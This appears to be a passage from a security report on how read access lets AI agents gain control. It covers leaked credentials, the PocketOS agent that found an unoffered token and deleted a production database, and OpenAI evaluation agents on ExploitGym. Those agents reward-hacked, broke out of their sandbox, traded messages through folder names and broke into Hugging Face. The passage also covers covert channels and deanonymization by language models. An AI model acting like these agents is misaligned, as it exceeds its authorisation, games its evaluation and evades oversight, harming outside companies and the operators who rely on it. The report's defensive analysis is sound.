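Only 107 skills, or 0.6% of the sample, had credentials written into them, so the 3.1% is not the share of skills that contain somebody's working password. Most of the careless skills exposed a credential belonging to whoever ran them. Developers had left in debugging statements that print tokens to the screen, and agent software copies printed output into the model's context, so an agent that runs such a skill sees the token without searching for it. These statements accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills.

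The study covers one marketplace and could trace how credentials move through code only in Python and JavaScript, so it probably missed some leaks. Neither source measures how likely an agent is to come across a working secret during an ordinary task, but they show that secrets are common enough for an operator with many agents to expect it to happen sometimes.

### The AWS intrusion of November 2025

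In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) describe an intrusion into a company's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. They work for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. The intruder was apparently a person using a language model, not an agent acting alone. The evidence that a model was involved is circumstantial and includes the speed of the work, code that refers to a nonexistent software repository, and attempts to enter accounts whose numbers were made up.

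The company had left working keys in storage that anyone on the internet could read, next to data for its AI models. The keys belonged to an account that had AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy and other rights. The later steps depended on those other rights, so this is not a case of read-only access alone turning into full control.

| Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the first keys | Public read access to the storage |
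| Surveying services, accounts and roles | The read-only policy |
| Altering one of the company's cloud programs | Write permission attached to the same keys |
| Creating new keys for an administrator | The administrative role under which that program ran |
| Collecting stored secrets, logs and internal data | The administrator's new keys |

The intruder went from the first keys to an administrator's keys in eight minutes, then spread the activity over 19 identities. Reading contributed a good deal to that speed. The intruder surveyed at least ten services, including the one that stored the company's secrets, and used the survey to look for accounts with administrative rights. Even with the survey, the intruder tried and failed to take on several administrative roles, and the first account targeted through the altered program had "admin" in its name but no administrative rights.

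If the keys had been truly read-only, the intruder would still have had a detailed map of the company's systems, but nothing in Brucato and Clark's account indicates that the map alone would have led to administrator access. In their account, the intruder listed what was in the secrets service early on but collected the secrets themselves only after gaining an administrator's keys. Permission to see that a secret exists can be separate from permission to see its value, so an operator who gives an agent read access should know which of the two it includes.

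### The PocketOS database deletion

At PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their reservations and payments, an AI agent did the searching itself. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account by Crane, the company's founder. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

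The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent used it to delete a volume that held the live database, which disappeared in nine seconds along with the backups stored with it.

Railway confirms the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and that Railway's interface honoured the request as it would one from an automated script. Bearer credentials are supposed to work this way. The service could not detect that PocketOS had meant the token for domains, or that the program using it had not been given it.

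Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice clear. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens he lists limit where they can be used, but Crane wanted limits on what a token could do. A token for the live project might still have been able to delete that project's database. Only the OAuth option, which Railway designed for outside apps, has what Abdelwahab calls granular permissions.

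Crane wrote while the data was still missing and his customers were working from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and changed its interface to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard for human users already did.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused it, but this one fits the rest of the incident, which looks like a bad repair rather than an attempt to gain lasting access. The agent still went well beyond its task to get a credential that nobody had offered it.

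The agent was able to make the deletion because it could send requests to Railway from the developer's machine as well as read the token. A proxy that allowed only GET requests would have stopped this particular deletion, which the agent sent as a POST. An agent that could open files but had no network connection could only have reported that the token was there.

### When a readable secret gives little control

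These cases support the claim that an agent gains the rights a bearer credential carries by reading it, as long as the credential still works and the agent can reach a service that accepts it. This is a narrower claim than "read access equals control". Whether the agent uses those rights depends on the model and the situation.

Short lifetimes mainly protect against old copies of a credential. A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in last month's logs. Old copies make up much of what GitGuardian counts, and about 60% of the policy violations in its data involve long-lived credentials. But a fresh one-hour token with the same rights would have been enough for the AWS intruder, who needed eight minutes to gain administrator access, and for the PocketOS deletion, which took seconds.

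Narrow scope helps regardless of timing. If PocketOS's token had covered only domains, the agent might have caused a nuisance by breaking the company's web addresses, but the database would have been unharmed. But someone has to choose that scope in advance, and the service has to offer it.

Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the output enters the model's context. This would deal with the debugging statements they found, but a filter can miss credentials in formats it does not recognise. The most complete protection is to keep credentials where the agent cannot read them.

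### Credential brokering

With credential brokering, a separate service, the broker, holds the credential. The agent names a connection, such as the company's GitHub account, and describes what it wants to retrieve or do. The broker adds the credential outside the agent's environment and forwards the request, but only to the address registered for that connection. The agent receives the reply without seeing the credential.

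On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, each with a single connection, and wrote down in advance what a secure result would be for each of 16 checks. Some checks looked for the credential in the places where programs usually keep one. Others sent requests to three "echo" services, which reply with a copy of whatever they receive, and to unrelated services that should have received no credential.

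All 16 checks gave the expected result. GitHub accepted a request as coming from an authenticated user, although the code that made the request contained no credential, and the echo services returned no sign of one. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no working network would also have leaked nothing. On the second connection, a provider of economic data refused the request because the vault had put the secret in a part of it that the provider does not check. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration failure that disclosed nothing.

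The sixteen checks show that the basic mechanism worked that day with one service, but they provide little evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, which might send a credential to a new address, or what happens if an approved destination is itself compromised. They also did not run a prompt-injection benchmark, which they consider the most valuable next step. An independent test would be more convincing, given who makes the product.

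They scored the risk from eight threats before and after brokering, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for connections with excessive rights from 20 to 15. These are the judgments of people with a stake in the product, but the ordering makes sense because a broker hides the secret but doesn't reduce the access it grants.

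Brokering would have helped PocketOS only if no tokens were left outside the vault and the vault's connection to Railway had narrower rights. The agent found its token in a stray file, and a vault can't protect copies left elsewhere. Even if PocketOS had moved every token into a vault and deleted the copies, the agent could still have requested the volume's deletion if the vault's connection had the same account-wide rights. The vault would have supplied the credential, and the database would have been deleted without the agent ever seeing a secret.

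Abdelwahab recommends a similar arrangement to Railway's customers. Agents connect through a server that Railway runs, with short-lived tokens, no tokens stored on disk, and access only to the projects the user selects. He writes that because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The fixed set does rule out requests that Railway did not anticipate, but his claim is too strong because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or at the wrong moment.

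A vault also gathers many secrets in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for applications on its platform, and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues cite this as a reason for platforms to make credentials easy to replace and cancel. They also recommend that a fixed policy outside the model check each request's destination, method and content, and that a person approve deletions, payments, changes of privilege and bulk exports. For PocketOS, a rule allowing this connection to change only domains would have prevented the deletion, whether or not the agent could read the token.

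## Reconnaissance and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The agent at PocketOS had to search for a token before it could use one. That search was a form of reconnaissance, which means gathering information about systems, accounts and people before acting on them. Most of what an agent can learn this way isn't secret, such as a staff directory, a diagram of the company's network or a list of the programs on a server. None of these gives the agent new permissions, but it can use them together to work out which systems are worth trying and which credentials those systems accept.

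The best-documented case of agents doing reconnaissance on a large scale is the intrusion of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had more than read-only access. They could run programs in their own environment and they exploited several software flaws, so the case cannot show that observation alone is enough to take control of a company's systems. But investigators reconstructed the intrusion in enough detail to separate what the agents read from what else they did, which makes it possible to see what observation contributed.

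### Passive and active reconnaissance

MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that sorts techniques by what the attacker wants to achieve. Its Reconnaissance category includes gathering information "actively or passively" about an organisation, its infrastructure or its staff to plan later steps. Discovery applies once the attacker has some access to a system and, as MITRE describes it, is trying to learn what surrounds the point of entry and what they can control from there. A third category, Credential Access (TA0006), concerns stolen passwords, keys and tokens. CISA, a US government agency, uses the same name and number in its guidance.

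In passive reconnaissance, an attacker uses information they can already see, such as public web pages or files on a machine they have entered. In active reconnaissance, they send requests to the target to see how it responds. Either method is often enough. According to MITRE's *Gather Victim Network Information* (2020), attackers can learn about a network by scanning it or by consulting data already accessible online. Once inside, they can find other machines by querying the network or reading files on the machine they are using, according to MITRE's *Remote System Discovery*.

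The main practical difference is that the target can more easily notice active probing, which produces unusual traffic. On 27 June 2026, for example, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was checking which services responded across its research network, and staff traced the activity to agents in an evaluation. An agent that reads a document it has permission to open leaves at most an ordinary entry in an access log.

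A company that lets an assistant read its internal documents puts the assistant at the stage that ATT&CK calls Discovery, which an outside attacker would have to break in to reach. The assistant may never do anything harmful with what it reads, but if it starts looking for a way around an obstacle, or follows a planted instruction, it is already inside the company's outer defences.

### What a map of the environment adds

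In Miller and Shapiro's model, authority depends on a chain of permitted contacts. An agent can learn from a map of the environment that such a chain exists and where it starts, but the map doesn't create the chain.

Suppose an agent has found 20 credentials and knows of 50 systems. Without more information, it has up to 1,000 combinations to try. Nearly all of them will fail, and security staff look for repeated failed sign-ins. If the agent then reads a document that lists which credential belongs to which system, its permissions don't change, but it needs only 20 attempts, all of which may succeed.

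A map also shows how minor weaknesses fit together. A reviewer who assesses them one at a time may reasonably accept each one. For example, a user's leaked token affects only that user, and a server that processes uploaded files is working as intended. Together they may be serious if the token allows uploads and the server mishandles some files. Drawing on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI warns in its technical report that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes that are hard to see by assessing each weakness separately.

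Reconnaissance may also show that there is no route to the target, or its findings may be wrong. The AWS intruder, for instance, failed several times to gain administrative access despite the survey. Reconnaissance helps an attacker choose better what to try next, but how much that helps depends on what the system allows.

### How agents change reconnaissance

Attackers studied their targets long before they had AI, but agents can make this work cheaper, faster and more thorough. A person searching ten thousand files will probably skim or sample them, while an agent can read every file, and its operator can run more agents at the same time to read other files.

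Sysdig, which analysed the AWS intrusion, recorded a case in May 2026 in which an agent did much of this work. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an attacker who exploited a flaw in a marimo notebook, a tool for running data-analysis code in a web browser. A language-model agent then moved through the victim's systems in four steps and copied an internal database, all within an hour. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the attacker found two cloud credentials on the first machine and used them to retrieve a private key from a store of secrets. The attacker needed a software exploit to enter the first machine, but the agent used what it read there to get into the next system.

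In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used Claude Code for reconnaissance and intrusion against about 30 targets. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* compares this with a later campaign in which one person used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, and concludes that a breach on this scale would previously have required a team.

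None of these attacks was compared with the same attack carried out without AI, so they don't show how much time or labour the agents saved. The attackers in these cases also wanted to break in, whereas at Hugging Face no human attacker chose the target, and the agents' task did not require them to attack anyone outside their test environment.

### The evaluation behind the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data on the target system that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store they all shared.

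OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to examine what had happened, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

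Before they had contacted anyone outside, the agents learned by browsing the package store, Artifactory, that other agents existed and were worth contacting. Artifactory did not separate its users' activity, so an agent browsing the stored files could see what others had fetched. On 8 July, an agent with a task it considered impossible noticed this. It had also found that it could create folders, and it began leaving messages in the folder names. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. As on the German wiki, the agents needed both a place they could read and some way of writing to it.

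Agents had shared notes through Artifactory before, and one had already turned to Hugging Face. On 13 May, during training, an agent could not find a file that its task required. It reasoned that the exercise had probably come from Hugging Face, searched the site and tried a token that a user had accidentally made public. OpenAI found this only in its later investigation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reasoned in much the same way, but had far more time and many more helpers.

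OpenAI took the original Artifactory system offline on 5 July, after agents gained administrative control of it and their activity caused an outage. It rebuilt the system with tighter restrictions and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again, and over the following days they exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it relay their requests. They also took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as an outside base.

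### From a public dataset to production secrets

Once online, agents in several evaluation runs inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets and benchmarks, might have material related to their tasks. On 9 July one agent found a dataset there with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test. The owner approved access requests by hand, so the agent asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

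The next morning another agent found some credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset. OpenAI counts 14 valid user credentials with write access to the site, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two working ones. Either way, one would have been enough to upload a dataset. The agent posted what it had found to the message board, where agents in other runs could use it.

Early on 11 July, the same agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset secretly designed to exploit a flaw in one of Hugging Face's servers. When the server processed the dataset, it returned the contents of some of its internal files, including credentials for the production systems that run the live site. Less than half an hour later, the production credentials were on the message board. Nobody had yet run a command on Hugging Face's servers. An agent first did so about eleven and a half hours after the server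 first returned files, by exploiting a second flaw.

Hugging Face's early account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), did not give this order of events. Published on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible, it described two ways the intruder had run code but did not mention a separate stage of reading files. The company's later timeline separates reading files from running code. Its summary, quoted by the security expert Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the first flaw also exposed the source code of the program that processed the datasets. Both flaws involved the same data-loading component, so reading the code may have helped the agents find the second one, although neither company says it did.

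OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 workers, the programs that process datasets for the site, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also gained administrative access to one connected cluster (a group of machines managed together) and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from their first command on a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

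Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, mostly from records that the agents left on their outside base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks this total down by day. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. The day labelled "reconnaissance", 10 July, had 1,135, or about 6% of the total. The labels give each day's main theme, and the agents continued to survey their surroundings after they had broken in, so reading may have made up more than 6% of the activity.

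The damage to users was limited for an intrusion of this size. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and some operational records of search queries. The agents could have taken much more, which fits the view that they were looking for something related to their tasks.

### Which steps were reading

Some of the main steps required only reading, others depended on a credential the agents had already read, and others required an exploit or a write. These groups overlap.

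| Step | What it required |
|---|---|
| Reaching the internet from the sandbox | Software exploit |
| Inferring that Hugging Face might hold useful material | Reading |
| Finding users' credentials in a public dataset | Reading |
| Uploading the dataset that exposed server files | Credential already read, and a write |
| Obtaining production secrets from those files | Software exploit that returned data |
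| Running commands on Hugging Face's workers | Software exploit, and a write |
| Listing about 54 connected Kubernetes destinations | Credential read through a compromised worker |
| Reading ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset | Credential already read |
| Creating a privileged container in a connected cluster | Access gained from earlier steps, and a write |
| Downloading private source code | Credentials read on compromised systems |

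Only two of these steps consisted purely of reading, and the agents could not have reached either from inside the sandbox without first exploiting Artifactory. Obtaining the production secrets came closest to reading that led directly to control. The agents obtained the server's files without making it run any of their commands, but an agent first had to upload something, which normally requires an account. The agents had tried to create accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen no sign that any attempt succeeded, so the credentials from the public dataset were probably essential.

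An agent restricted to fetching web pages could have found the same 14 credentials and might have used them to read their owners' private data. It could not have uploaded the dataset, so it could not have entered Hugging Face's own systems that way. A GET-only rule would have limited the intrusion considerably without protecting those users.

Reading helped the agents more once they were inside. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system, and several of these worked immediately, without a further exploit. Much of the agents' later movement consisted of finding a credential in one place and using it in another. A list of the flaws they exploited would include a handful of serious events but leave out this movement.

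### Where the agents got no further

A GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the exploit on a different worker and obtained the temporary credentials of the machine that worker ran on. Hugging Face's Kubernetes system recognised these as valid and let the agent read information about that machine and the worker's own container. It denied the agent's attempts to list resources elsewhere in the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets.

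Here least privilege worked as intended, because an intruder with the machine's credentials got no more access than the machine needed. Late on 11 July, however, another agent used a different credential from a compromised worker to read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's tool for managing access to its clusters. This secret revealed the 54 destinations and allowed the agent to take a complete inventory of one cluster, though not to change it. Narrow permissions on one credential offer little protection if a broader credential is readable from the same place, and when agents share what they find, only one of them needs to find the broader credential.

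Some of the agents' reconnaissance led nowhere. One of the most active coordinators on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the systems that hosted the ExploitGym targets, though Wijk and colleagues could not determine why it thought so. The coordinator assigned other agents to look for a connection, but they found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

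On 13 July Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out and cancelled credentials. Some agents noted that their tokens had stopped working. They still had detailed information about the company's network but could not use it for the moment. Most of the agents had already stopped running by then. A large group had stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

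### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to reward hacking, since the agents looked for ways to get a passing score without exploiting the flaws they had been given. The report describes reward hacking as a common problem that became much worse because some tasks were impossible, the agents could work for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work.

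There is strong evidence that many of the test's tasks were impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimated that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible. They had not meant to include impossible targets, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a particular flaw allows an attack.

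Agents usually had no reason to look beyond a solvable task. When the task was impossible, an agent had tried everything the task allowed and still had time left. The longer it worked, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and find the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far more time to reason than its commercial products allow.

Training had also rewarded this kind of exploration. OpenAI's review found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on, in at least one of the runs that produced the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a test website and make it show a particular update time, but the page had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full administrative rights, and used them to change the time. The reconnaissance succeeded only because somebody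 had given the browser rights it did not need. The agent received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

This suggests that broken tasks in training can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. A model that never meets an obstacle has little to gain from looking around. If some of its tasks can be completed only by finding an unintended resource, training will teach it to search for one, and it may keep doing so in situations where its developers would want it to give up.

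After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. With the software and instructions that accompany its released products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler setup it uses for research models. This is encouraging for customers, and it shows that what agents do with access depends heavily on how their operators deploy them. But the reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If one run in ten compromised something under research conditions, one in a thousand still would after a hundredfold reduction. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research systems. The comparison also changes the software and the instructions together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

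### The agents' stated reasons

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that finding solutions was a less important goal.

Many of the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had used a public paper about ExploitGym to work out how the test generated its flags. They also concluded from the paper that the scorer would check whether an agent had obtained its flag by exploiting the intended flaw. They expected it to reject a flag they had only calculated, so they looked for information about the scorer that might help them deceive it.

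The agents were wrong about the check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Hundreds of agents helped attack another company partly because they had drawn a wrong conclusion from something they had read. With more accurate information, they might have considered the attack unnecessary, though they would still have cheated on the test.

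Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, to find out why they joined. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
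| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the system they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were interested mainly in the scorer, and about 30% mainly in solutions or earlier attempts. But 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions, so the disagreement with OpenAI and Hugging Face is largely about emphasis. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials more generally are the most relevant to whether this was power-seeking, because their interest went beyond any particular information about the test.

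These figures are approximate, because Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons and did not have time to check the results in detail. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the intrusion, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. An agent's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what caused its behaviour. OpenAI gave the researchers free use of its models but did not pay them, and it could remove non-public information from what they published.

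The timing of the attack indicates more clearly how much the agents valued read access. About 20% of the agents on the message board were involved in the Hugging Face work before one of them confirmed that it could read the server's files. The share then rose to more than 90%. The busiest hour for joining came at least seven hours before anyone ran a command on Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in all, many with no specific plan for the files. The agent that later ran the first command hoped to find other agents' records of the same task, and reasoned that even failed attempts might contain new ideas.

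The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent, however, decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered using an account it had found on the compromised Modal application to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. It asked the message board first, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

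No agent in the transcripts tried to warn a human, though Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it. Some of these decided that reporting the problem was not part of their task, and others saw no obvious way to report it and did not look for one.

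## Side channels and inference from permitted data

The agents on OpenAI's message board worked out ExploitGym's flags from a public paper, although nobody had shown them a flag. An observer can often infer something that no single source discloses. Permissions rarely prevent this, because the observer is allowed to see each piece of evidence the inference relies on.

### Inference, side channels and covert channels

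Inference means combining facts the observer is allowed to read and working out another that nobody gave them. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the size of a message. A covert channel requires two cooperating parties. One deliberately changes something the system's designers never meant to carry messages, and the other watches it.

The last term comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which discusses how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. Lampson notes that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

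He sorts the possible leaks into three groups. The program may put data into storage that the program's owner can read. It may encode a few bits in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. Or it may use a covert channel, for example by making the computer run faster or slower while another program measures the speed.

One of Lampson's examples shows how a program with only read permission can send data out. Some systems refuse to let anyone write to a file while another program has it open. A program can then signal by opening and closing the file, because the program's owner can find out whether the file is in use. Lampson classed this as a misuse of storage, but later writers usually call it a covert channel. His remedy was to let the confined program keep reading from a private copy, so that nobody else could tell what it had open.

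Lampson thought total isolation would prevent every leak but was impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He suggested that the customer decide in advance everything the program puts into these channels, and that the system slow the program down if necessary to enforce this. A customer who finds this too burdensome can instead limit how much data gets out. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. In OpenAI's tests in October 2026, its models found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks, which suggests that his doubt is still justified.

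### Working out a salary from two averages

In a textbook example of inference, a company publishes the average salary of a ten-person team, which is 50,000. One person leaves, and the next report gives the average of the remaining nine as 48,000. If those nine salaries haven't changed, a reader can calculate that the person who left earned 68,000.

- Total before: 10 × 50,000 = 500,000
- Total after: 9 × 48,000 = 432,000
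- The leaver's salary: 500,000 − 432,000 = 68,000

Neither report contains anyone's salary, but a reader with access to both can work one out without further permission. The calculation assumes that nobody else's pay changed and that the averages are exact. If the company had rounded both averages to the nearest hundred, the answer could be wrong by up to 950, but a curious colleague would still learn most of what they wanted to know.

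Many organisations refuse to publish statistics about very small groups. A minimum group size of five would not help here, because both groups are larger than that. They differ by one person, so comparing their statistics discloses information about that person. Nobody has to plan the comparison, since any statistic that a company updates regularly will produce such pairs as people join and leave. An assistant with access to the company's reports and staff announcements could find all of these pairs, which a human reader probably wouldn't bother to do.

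### How many facts identify a person

The leaver in this example was easy to name because everyone knew who had left. When an observer does not know who a person is, each fact about them reduces the number of candidates, and information theory measures that reduction in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates. Since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, roughly 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the eight billion alive.

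A fact that is true of a proportion *p* of people provides −log₂ *p* bits of identifying information, so rare facts provide more than common ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked through several examples using 2007 population figures.

| Fact about an unknown person | Bits |
|---|---|
| Gender | 1 |
| Star sign | 3.58 |
| Birthday, without the year | 8.51 |
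| Lives in Moscow | 9.30 |
| Lives in ZIP code 90210, Beverly Hills (21,733 people) | 18.21 |
| Lives in ZIP code 40203, Louisville (452 people) | 23.81 |

Someone's birthday, gender and residence in the Louisville ZIP code add up to 33.32 bits of information, which EFF considers probably enough to identify them. But if the 730 combinations of birthday and gender were equally likely, only a little over half of the ZIP code's 452 residents would have a unique one.

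The bits from different facts can be added together only when the facts are independent. An observer who already knows a person's birthday learns nothing from their star sign. If the observer knows only that the birthday is in December, learning that the person is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits instead of the full 3.58. An observer who adds up overlapping facts as if they were independent will therefore think the person is easier to identify than they are.

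Averages can also mislead, because some people are harder to identify than others. Cook estimates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth together supply about 29.7 bits, more than the 28 to 29 needed for the population of the United States. Yet Latanya Sweeney's study of 1990 census data found that the combination identified only 87% of Americans. People in crowded ZIP codes are more likely to share a date of birth with a neighbour of the same sex.

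Singling a person out is different from naming them. An observer who knows that exactly one person fits a description still needs another record, such as a voter roll or a professional profile, to connect the description to a name. An agent that can search the web can find many such records.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy mathematically limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals of having their information in a dataset. The publisher adds random noise to each result, so that the same result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing.

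To state this exactly, let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the randomised procedure that produces the published result. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon). At 0.1, including a person can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so an observer learns very little about that person from the result. At 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at 5 it is about 148, which is almost no guarantee.

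Suppose the company in the salary example pays nobody more than 100,000 and chooses an ε of 1. A standard method would add noise with an average size of 100,000 to the payroll total before dividing by the number of staff. Someone who repeated the subtraction would then be off by about 150,000 on average, too much to reveal that the leaver earned 68,000.

However, the noise typically makes the published average for ten people wrong by 10,000. In a company of 10,000 people, the same amount of noise would change the average by about 10, which is negligible. NIST warns that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias against them. A health agency using this method could publish accurate figures for a whole country but poor ones for a minority in one town.

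The guarantee also weakens with each release. Two reports with an ε of 1 have a combined ε of 2, so the publisher has to set a total budget and stop answering when it runs out. If several agents can ask questions and share the answers, as OpenAI's agents did, they need to draw on a single budget.

Differential privacy limits only what someone's inclusion in the data reveals, so even a small ε does not prevent every inference about a person. If the company publishes a pay scale and the leaver's job title, anyone can look up the salary without the averages. Differential privacy also doesn't help if the agent can open the payroll file, so the operator has to give the agent access only to the noisy answers.

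### Identifying people from what they write

People also reveal a great deal in ordinary prose, which has no published statistic to add noise to. Until recently, the work of reading it all protected most of them. A skilled investigator could often identify the person behind an anonymous account, but it took hours, and few people were worth that much effort.

Language models reduced the cost of such inference. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including location, income and place of birth, from the comments on 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 placed one commenter in Melbourne because they complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city. The best result was 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times their speed.

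Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves by reading them, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers rather than with verified facts about the users. The figures still support their main point, which concerns cost. Commercial anonymisation tools removed obvious personal details but did not solve the problem, because the models could still use regional slang and context.

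*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can go beyond inferring a person's city or income and identify the person. It reports precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all findable people whom the system correctly identifies. A system that guesses only when it is nearly certain will have high precision and lower recall.

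In one experiment, an agent with web search tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A model removed the links and other direct identifiers before the agent saw the material. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. Other experiments gave models a fixed set of accounts to match.

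| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Naming Hacker News users by searching the web | 90% | 67% |
| Finding the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 99% | 45.1% |
| Matching Reddit users' older posts to ones at least a year newer | 99% | About a third |
| Matching Reddit users across film communities, from film opinions alone | 99% | 2.8% |

On the LinkedIn task, an older statistical method adapted from a study of Netflix ratings had a recall of 0.1%. The film result looks weak partly because most of these users had mentioned very few of the same films in both places. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. As the arithmetic of bits would predict, users who revealed more were much easier to identify.

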